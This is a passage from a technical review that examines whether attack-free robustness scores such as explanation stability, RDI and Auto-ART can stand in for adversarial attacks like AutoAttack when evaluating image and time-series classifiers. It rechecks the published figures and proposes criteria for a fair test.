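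Suppose an input in the simplified problem has five features, one of which is 1 or −1 and determines the class, while the other four are 0. A linear model that adds up all five classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each feature. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.2 can reach the decision boundary. A classifier that ignored all values smaller than 0.5 in magnitude would withstand any change below 0.5, so the linear model's slopes at the four features that are 0 are a weakness. A product score with Gradient×Input counts only one of the five slopes, because those four features have attributions of zero.

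The results on adversarial training make product scores harder to compare between models. Attributions and gradients tend to pick out the same features in an adversarially trained model, but may not in an ordinary one. A difference between two models' scores can therefore partly reflect how much their attributions and gradients overlap, regardless of how easy either model is to attack.

### Stable explanations and robust predictions

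*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes prediction robustness from attribution robustness. A model has prediction robustness if its predicted class stays the same when the input changes within a given budget, and attribution robustness if its attributions stay similar. The paper cites earlier work that connects the two through Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change.

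The stability of a model's explanations doesn't always reflect its robustness, even for simple functions. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient explanations are perfectly stable however easy it is to attack. A model whose margin is 1 + 0.01 · sin(100x) can't be fooled, because the margin never falls below 0.99, but its gradient varies between −1 and 1.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested the connection in image classifiers. For pairs of images, they searched for a small change to one image that would make its explanation resemble the other's. They measured stability as the squared distance between the two explanations after this attack, so a larger distance means a more stable explanation.

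At first, the two properties rose together. As Chen and colleagues strengthened adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 34.9% and the remaining distance from 6.2 to 11.6, in units of 10⁻⁷. They then added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the explanation when random noise was added to the image. These are the results for a small convolutional network with Gradient×Input explanations:

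| Dataset | Distance: penalty | Distance: no extra term | Distance: reward | Robust accuracy: penalty | Robust accuracy: no extra term | Robust accuracy: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61.5 | 298.7 | 657.2 | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.27 | 6.91 | 7.59 | 35.3% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.93 | 13.65 | 14.97 | 18.0% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1.57 | 1.73 | 2.61 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

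The extra term changed the distance by a factor of about 11 on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10, while robust accuracy hardly changed. An undefended CIFAR-10 network had 0% robust accuracy, but its distance was 6.2, so by this measure its explanations were far more stable than those of the network trained with the penalty.

Penalising changes in the explanation made it less stable by this measure. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty spreading explanations over more pixels, which makes those of any two images similar even before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the starting distance was 3.6 in the network trained with the penalty and 19.0 in the one trained with the reward. The attack removed 64% of the distance in one network and 60% in the other, so the explanations were about equally easy to move in relative terms. The measure therefore exaggerates how much the training changed stability on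 this dataset.

The paper's other results are less clear-cut. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 86.8% across the three kinds of training, and was higher than clean accuracy for every network. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the attack must have been too weak. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained with the reward had almost the same robust accuracy as one trained without it (29.3% compared with 29.1%), but much lower clean accuracy (39.2% compared with 67.2%). The implied attack success rates are 25% with the reward and 57% without it, so vulnerability more than halved by this measure, though it was almost unchanged when measured by robust accuracy.

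The study shows that training can change the stability of explanations with little effect on robust accuracy, so neither can be used to measure the other. It doesn't test attack-free scores, and its measure of stability itself requires an attack. The penalty made the attributions in the example images visibly broader and the reward made them narrower, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 35%. These networks would probably have received very different evenness scores, although they withstood attacks on all pixels about equally well.

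### Wrong predictions with familiar explanations

An attacker can also change the prediction and keep the explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on classifiers of time series such as sensor readings. The attacker knew both the classifier and the explanation method, and tried to turn a correct prediction into a chosen wrong one while keeping the explanation close to the original. The attacker could change each value by up to 10% of the range of the series.

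To measure similarity, Wang and colleagues treat the most important points in the original explanation as the correct answer and calculate how well the new explanation picks them out. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect match scores 1, and if the original marks 10% of the points, a random explanation scores about 0.1. The table compares their attack with PGD, which makes no attempt to preserve the explanation:

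| Dataset | Success, explanation preserved | Similarity | Success, PGD | Similarity, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (artificial data) | 88.4% | 0.834 | 85.7% | 0.254 |
| PAM (physical activity) | 60.5% | 0.850 | 59.7% | 0.687 |
| Epilepsy (brain recordings) | 19.4% | 0.766 | 19.1% | 0.658 |

Preserving the explanation didn't reduce the success rate on any of the datasets. The similarity figures appear to include failed attacks, so they don't directly measure how much the explanations changed when an attack worked. Even if the explanations hadn't changed at all in the failed attacks, the average similarity for successful ones would still be at least 0.81 on LowVar and 0.75 on PAM. On Epilepsy, four out of five attacks failed, so we can infer little about the successful ones from the average.

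The explanations in the table come from TimeX++, a method designed for time series. Integrated Gradients was harder to control. In the main experiments on PAM, similarity with Integrated Gradients was 0.713, compared with 0.646 under PGD.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating a stable explanation as evidence that a prediction is sound. A monitor that raises an alarm when the explanation changes would miss many of these attacks, and low SHAP drift under one attack doesn't rule out another attack that leaves the explanation unchanged. Like the image study, the experiment doesn't test scores computed from clean inputs.

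### Training to pass the score

Suppose a regulator approves a classifier only if the average gradient norm of its predicted class score is below a threshold. The developer might add a gradient penalty to training, which can make the model more robust, as it did for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on ImageNet. But the developer could also subtract the largest class score from every class score. The predicted class score would then be zero for every input, so its gradient would be zero and the model would pass, but its predictions would be no more robust than before. Once a threshold exists, a metric's past correlation with robustness is weak evidence, because the developers of earlier models had no reason to lower the metric this way.

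How easily a developer can pass without improving the model depends on which output the score uses:

| Change to the model | Gradient of one class score | Gradient of its probability | Margin divided by its gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same function to every class score | Changes | Same | Same |
| Multiply every class score by 10 | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Flatten the output around the test inputs | Changes | Changes | Changes |

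The margin divided by its gradient norm is the best of the three, but the last kind of change can still distort it. Training could flatten the margin at a test input, making the estimated distance to the boundary infinite while the boundary stays close, as with the margin 1 − 4t² in the earlier examples. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since training for a high score at particular inputs may be enough.

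Small ripples in the loss can shift the score in the opposite direction. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a shallow, high-frequency sine wave to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. A wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 1,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it can change the ℓ1 norm of the gradient by up to 3,072. A similar wave in one class score would also change the margin's gradient, so a robust model could fail the threshold.

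If the score includes attributions, they should explain the margin, and the evaluator should fix the baseline in advance. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that process the same handwritten digits in the same way, except that one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical, but Gradient×Input gives different attributions, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, which means black for the first network and white for the second. For a white pixel with a gradient of 2, Gradient×Input gives an attribution of 2 in the first network and 0 in the second.

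Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same attributions if the baseline is a black image, whatever number represents black. A rule that always sets the baseline to the number zero would let a developer change the score by recoding the input. Letting the developer choose the baseline would be worse, because a baseline identical to the input makes every attribution zero.

An evaluator can make flattening harder by keeping the test inputs secret and computing the score independently. This helps if the developer has flattened the output only around known inputs, but a rounding step or saturated units in the model can also flatten it around inputs the developer has never seen.

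## Testing scores against strong attacks: RDI and Auto-ART

An evaluator who computes a score independently, on secret inputs, still has to check whether it reflects robustness. Evaluators usually do this by comparing the score with the results of attacks, but the comparison is less reliable when the attacks are weak.

### What an attack result proves

Running the model on a successful adversarial example confirms the error. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter a prediction, gives evidence in the other direction:

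| Result for one input | What it establishes under the stated threat model |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | The model fails on this input |
| An attack fails | Nothing |
| A certificate exists | No attack can succeed on this input |
| The certification method fails | Nothing |
| An attack-free score is high or low | Nothing, without evidence linking the score to attacks |

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 test inputs wrong, either before or after an attack, and a certification method proves that 35 of the other 60 are safe. Robust accuracy on these inputs is then between 35% and 60%, and a score of 0.7 doesn't narrow that range.

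Evaluators can't rely on certification for every model. *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) notes that certification is difficult for large networks and that the distances it guarantees are often far too cautious. Certification software can also be wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

Attacks alone don't prove a ranking either. If they reduce model A to a robust accuracy of 60% and model B to 50%, stronger attacks might reduce A to 40% and B only to 45%. To prove that A is more robust, an evaluator would need certificates for more than 50% of A's inputs. A score that agrees with a ranking from attacks therefore agrees with an estimate of the true ranking, though that estimate may be very good.

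### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual reference is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 10. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth is Square Attack.

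An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives two reasons for combining them. Some attacks fail badly against particular models, but in its tests at least one of the four always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different inputs. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 inputs, and 20 of those inputs are the same, together they succeed on 60. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that robust accuracy was lower in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

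The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defended image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best-known ranking is for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The *RobustBench* paper reports evaluations of more than 120 models and invites researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For example, a copy of the table on Carlini's website lists a model with 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% under a stronger evaluation.

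Larger gaps are possible. Scionis and colleagues combined other attacks, using up to 12,000 passes through the model per image, and tested the combination on 13 defences they had not used to choose it. Under ℓ2 budgets, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13. It reduced the robust accuracy of an ImageNet model trained by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues to 15.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 20.3%. Under ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on most models.

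### How RDI works

RDI, the Robustness Difference Index, uses neither input gradients nor attributions, so it shows how well a quite different attack-free score can do. Song and colleagues reason that a model is harder to attack if it groups the inputs of each class tightly and keeps the classes far apart. They run clean inputs through the network and record a vector of features for each one. The centre of a class is the average vector of the inputs that the model assigns to it. No correct labels are needed. The score compares two distances:

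- IntraD is the average distance from an input's vector to the centre of its class.
- InterD is the average distance from the class centres to their common mean.

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust model. If two classes have their centres at −3 and 3, and inputs lie 1 away from their own class's centre on average, RDI is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. If that average distance grows to 2, RDI falls to about 0.33. Multiplying all the features by ten doesn't change RDI.

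*ROBY* starts from the same idea. Song and colleagues object that it rescales distances separately for each model, which makes scores hard to compare across models. ROBY also measures the separation of every pair of classes, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with 10 classes to 19,900 with 200.

RDI doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't distort it the way it distorts CLEVER. Goodfellow's staircase would hardly change the features of clean images, so RDI would rightly stay almost the same.

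But RDI also doesn't measure how quickly the features change when the input changes. Two networks that produce identical features for every clean test image would have the same RDI, even if an attacker could greatly change the features of only one of them by adding a faint pattern that none of those images contains.

A developer can also change a model's RDI without changing its behaviour. Suppose the last layer before the output has two features. The class centres are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and every input lies 2 away from its centre along the second feature. RDI is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. If the developer multiplies the first feature by 10 and divides that feature's output weights by 10, every class score stays the same, but RDI rises to (30 − 2)/30, or 0.93.

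Song and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which features RDI uses. They describe the features as the output of the second-to-last layer, but also as having one entry per class, which is normally true of the class scores. If the features are the class scores, adding the same input-dependent amount to every class score can change RDI without changing any of the model's decisions.

### RDI's agreement with attacks

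Song and colleagues tested RDI on five image datasets, with six networks each, or seven for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For each network, they averaged the success rates of four attacks: PGD, a variant of FGSM with a random start, CW and Square Attack. They also tested five speech-recognition networks with one audio attack. Their results allow a comparison of RDI with ROBY and with clean accuracy, by counting how many pairs of networks each measure puts in the wrong order:

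| Dataset | Pairs | Wrong, RDI | Wrong, ROBY | Wrong, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Speech commands | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

RDI orders the networks perfectly on all six datasets, which can't be luck. ROBY does about as well as guessing on the first three, although its developers claim it orders networks by attack success. On CIFAR-100, ranking the networks by clean accuracy works just as well as RDI, so we can learn little about robustness from that result. Clean accuracy has an advantage because the attack success rates appear to include inputs that the network got wrong without any attack. If we count only inputs the network classified correctly without an attack, two of the Tiny-ImageNet networks change places and RDI gets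 one pair wrong.

However, the attacks were a weak reference. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 0.1, but PGD took 10 steps of 0.0025, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.025. Rajhans and Khawarey's first PGD attack had the same flaw. Square Attack beat PGD on all six CIFAR-10 networks, even though it used only 200 iterations and no gradients.

This matters because the networks in the comparison had no defences. AutoAttack cut the robust accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models to 0% with a budget of only 1/255. Song and colleagues allowed more than twice that on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and about 25 times as much on CIFAR-10. A strong attack would probably have fooled every network on nearly every image, leaving no ranking of networks for RDI to predict. RDI seems to predict how well ordinary networks withstand short attacks, which may be useful but isn't the same as robustness.

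Averaging the success rates of the four attacks adds to the problem, since an attacker would use whichever one works. For the least robust CIFAR-100 network, success rates ranged from 80% for CW to 93% for the FGSM variant, with an average of 88%.

Song and colleagues also trained the image networks with PGD and found that RDI rose for almost all of them. They don't report how well RDI ranks the adversarially trained networks against each other, which is harder and is what an evaluator of defences would need to do.

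Averaged over six networks and five datasets, RDI took 4.4 seconds and the PGD evaluation took 133.4 seconds, about 30 times as long. Most of the saving comes from RDI needing only one forward pass per image, while PGD ran for 10 or 40 steps. ROBY took about as long as RDI with ten classes, but with 200 classes it took 220 seconds and RDI took 9.

### Auto-ART's rank correlation

Auto-ART is an open-source testing tool that computes RDI and checks for gradient masking before it runs any attacks. Talluri validated it on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 43.2% to 71.1% under AutoAttack. This is a better test than the original because the models have real defences and the attacks are strong.

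Talluri reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between RDI and AutoAttack. He uses Kendall's version, which counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Ten models form 45 pairs. A correlation of 0.82 means that about four pairs are in the wrong order, since (41 − 4)/45 is 0.82. The reported 95% confidence interval, from 0.71 to 0.93, corresponds to roughly two to six wrong pairs.

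The paper's figures don't quite agree. Its table of individual models has only three pairs in the wrong order, which would give a correlation of 0.87. A later table gives 0.82 for the whole screening procedure, including the masking checks, and 0.78 for RDI alone. Talluri doesn't explain how the masking checks contribute to a ranking.

The models in each of the three misordered pairs differ in robust accuracy by at most 0.51 points. Such mistakes hardly matter for a rough sorting of models, but they do matter for a leaderboard, where neighbouring entries are often this close.

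Auto-ART's formula for RDI also differs from the original. It always divides by the distance between classes, even when the spread within classes is larger, and sets negative results to zero. It measures the distance between pairs of class centres, while the original measures from each centre to the common mean. For two classes centred at −3 and 3 with an average spread of 1, the original formula gives 0.67 and Auto-ART's gives (6 − 1)/6, or 0.83. Song and colleagues had criticised ROBY for the same combination of distances, one measured from a centre and the other between centres. The ten-model result therefore supports a variant of RDI and doesn't show that the original would do as well.

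#### A small sample from one leaderboard

All ten models share one dataset and one threat model, and Talluri doesn't say how he chose them from the many on the leaderboard. He used the same ten to set the cut-offs for "high", "moderate" and "low" robustness. He acknowledges that the method needs testing on other datasets and that a high rank correlation doesn't make the score's values meaningful for deciding whether to deploy a model.

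He also criticises the original study, not quite accurately, for testing only convolutional networks. Song and colleagues also tested two speech transformers and a vision transformer, which had both the highest RDI and the lowest attack success rate on Tiny-ImageNet.

A simpler score, the average norm of the loss gradient, does almost as well on the same models. Auto-ART computes it as part of its masking check. If we rank the ten models by this norm, smallest first, four pairs are in the wrong order and two are tied, which gives a correlation of about 0.78. The paper reports only 0.54 for this measure alone, which doesn't match the values it prints. Either way, comparing RDI with the gradient norm would have shown how much RDI adds on models like these.

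### What the 30-fold speed-up compares

Talluri also reports a speed-up of about 30, sometimes over PGD and sometimes over full AutoAttack. His measured times don't support the comparison with AutoAttack:

| Network | RDI | Full AutoAttack | Speed-up in the paper | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70 | 11.8 s | 5,420 s | 30.2 | 459 |
| WideResNet-28 | 5.2 s | 2,310 s | 29.8 | 444 |
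| ResNet-18 | 2.9 s | 1,080 s | 30.6 | 372 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a time of about 360 seconds per model for full AutoAttack. That would make the ratio 30, but it is far below all three times in the table. A ratio in the hundreds is more plausible, since AutoAttack can need thousands of passes per image. The figure of 30 probably comes from the original comparison with PGD.

The complete Auto-ART evaluation is only five to six times faster than AutoAttack. The speedup comes mainly from running different attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, which may also be weaker, and not from the screening. On the largest network, the screening takes 15 of the evaluation's 863 seconds, and the attacks take nearly all the rest.

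Screening saves the least computation on fragile models, because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests, AutoAttack averaged 192 passes per image for a model with a robust accuracy of 0%, and 6,691 for one with 67.8%. An evaluator who uses RDI to reject the weakest models therefore skips the shortest evaluations but still has to run the longest ones, on the models that look robust and most need checking.

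A wrong score wastes some computing time if the evaluator uses it only to decide which models to attack first, but it can leave a vulnerability undetected if the evaluator skips the attack because the score is high.

### The masking check

Auto-ART is also supposed to warn the evaluator when gradients are unreliable. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92%, or 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. He also chose the main threshold to reach 92% on these same 12 configurations, so the result doesn't show that the threshold would work on others. The paper's summary wrongly describes the 92% as the share of warnings that were correct, which can't be estimated without knowing how often the check raises a false alarm.

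RDI alone detected 5 of the 12 configurations (42%). Most of the detection comes from the average norm of the loss gradient, with a value above 0.1 counting as a warning. This rule is odd because masking often makes gradients vanish. On Goodfellow's staircase, the average norm is zero, so the model passes. The full check requires two of three signs: a large gradient norm, a gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and gradients that change a lot when noise is added to the input. A model whose gradients are zero everywhere can show only the second sign, so it passes the full check too.

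Among the ten RobustBench models, the gradient norm exceeded 0.1 only for the two with the lowest robust accuracy. One of these, at 60.27%, appears to match an entry in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard that lists 60.27% as the best known result, though the network's name there differs from Auto-ART's label. If it is the same model, nobody had found an attack that did better than AutoAttack, so the warning was probably a false alarm. The check may flag models with large gradients, which tend to be less robust, whether or not they mask their gradients.

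### Ordering individual inputs

Ranking the inputs to one model is a different task from ranking models, and simple baselines do well at it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared which of 500 CIFAR-10 images survive AutoAttack on different adversarially trained models. For 16 models without obvious defects, the average rank correlation between two models' results was 0.82. A baseline that used only how difficult each image is without an attack reached 0.79.

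Most of the agreement between models therefore comes from the images. A blurred picture of a cat that looks like a dog is hard for every classifier, and a small change is enough to make any of them fail. Even an attack-free score that reached 0.75 in such a test would do worse than a baseline with no information about gradients or attributions. Survival has only two outcomes, so many images are tied. Correlations from another study are comparable only if it treats ties the same way.

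The margin is the obvious baseline, and it takes one forward pass. Pan followed 1,000 images as a network lost robustness during training. The images that an attack could defeat early had a median margin of 1.02 while the network was still robust, compared with 1.62 for the others. Margins from one training run also predicted the order in which images became vulnerable in a second, independent run.

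To show that a score adds information beyond the margin, a researcher could compare inputs with nearly equal margins and see whether those with worse scores are easier to attack. The Android malware study lacks this check.

#### When the baseline fails

The training failure Pan studied also shows where a score could be more useful than clean difficulty. Some developers save time by training against a one-step attack like FGSM. Partway through, the network can lose nearly all its robustness to longer attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. In one run, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 training batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack was as high as 86%.

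Two of the finished networks make a good test case:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safeguard against the failure | 80.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Without the safeguard | 92.6% | 25.6% | 7.6% |

Clean accuracy ranks the networks in the wrong order. RDI might do the same, because it uses only clean inputs and a more accurate network may well separate its classes better. Neither Song and colleagues nor Talluri tested a network like this. Even a 50-step PGD attack overstates the second network's robust accuracy by 18 points.

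Different images also survive AutoAttack in a failed network. The rank correlation drops from 0.82 to 0.39, so general difficulty is a much poorer guide there. A score that still ordered the images correctly would provide information that the baseline lacks, but this can't be tested using only healthy models.

### When the reference ranking changes

The reference ranking depends on the perturbation budget for ImageNet models as well as for the CIFAR-10 defences mentioned earlier. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack rankings at ten budgets, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

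One of the changes involves the ImageNet model from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.9%, compared with 45.2% for a model from another group. At larger budgets, the other model has the higher robust accuracy. If the Rodríguez-Muñoz model is one of those trained with a gradient penalty, this reversal fits the earlier finding that the penalty works less well against larger changes to the input.

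No score that ignores the budget can match both orders, even if its rank correlation at the standard budget is perfect.

The choice of norm matters at least as much. Scionis and colleagues measure the area under each model's curve of robust accuracy over a range of budgets. They divide it by the area for an imaginary defence that is as hard to attack on each image as the best model in the study for that image. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one that ranks first under ℓ∞, with 87.7%, ranks 16th under ℓ2, with 54.2%. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks third under ℓ2 and 16th under ℓ∞.

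Talluri finds the same problem with his own tool. His ten models' robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the most damaging type of change than under ℓ∞ changes alone. But he compares RDI only with the ℓ∞ ranking, so RDI's correlation with worst-case robust accuracy is unknown.

Averaging over budgets makes a ranking more stable but hides the budget at which two models swap ranks. An evaluator who knows how large a change an attacker can make should use the success rate at that budget.

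### A fair test of replacement

To show that a score can replace attacks, researchers would have to test it on models they had not used to set thresholds, choose the formula or decide which layer to read. Scionis and colleagues did this with their combination of attacks, which they chose using 17 models and tested on 13 others. There should be more than a handful of test models, and they should include different architectures and training methods. The Fisher-information score matched the CW attack perfectly, but on only four models.

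The score and the attacks must also use the same threat model. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget, any gradient norm in the score should be an ℓ2 norm, and the success rates should come from ℓ2 attacks at the same budget. For phishing pages or malware, the attacks should make only changes that a real page or program could contain. Researchers should decide in advance whether to count inputs that the model already gets wrong.

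The reference needs to combine several strong attacks, as AutoAttack does. If a longer search still finds new errors, the reference isn't ready. The test should include models with masked gradients, networks like the one with 92.6% clean accuracy and 7.6% under AutoAttack, and tree ensembles if evaluators will use the score on them. For these models, the reference should include attacks that don't use gradients and attacks designed for the particular defence. Scionis and colleagues warn that their own combination, which uses only gradient-based attacks, doesn't faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients.

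A new score should then do better on the same models than alternatives that take little computation, such as clean accuracy, the margin, the gradient norm, and the margin divided by the gradient norm. Another alternative is to run AutoAttack on a random 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of the full test. If robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 60% on the full test set, the estimate from the sample will usually be within about 4 points of that, and each successful attack still proves that the model makes an error.

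A score can rank models well without accurately predicting attack success rates. Among Auto-ART's ten models, RDI correctly ranks the least robust one last. But a straight line fitted to RDI and robust accuracy for the other nine predicts that this model's robust accuracy is 54.7%, which is 11.5 points higher than the 43.2% AutoAttack found.

The researchers should therefore report the average error of the predicted success rates at several budgets and, separately, the largest error that makes a model look safer than it is. If a score is usually within 2 points but underestimates the attack success rate on one masked model by 80 points, its average error over 100 models is still small, but that one error could lead someone to deploy a model that is easy to attack.
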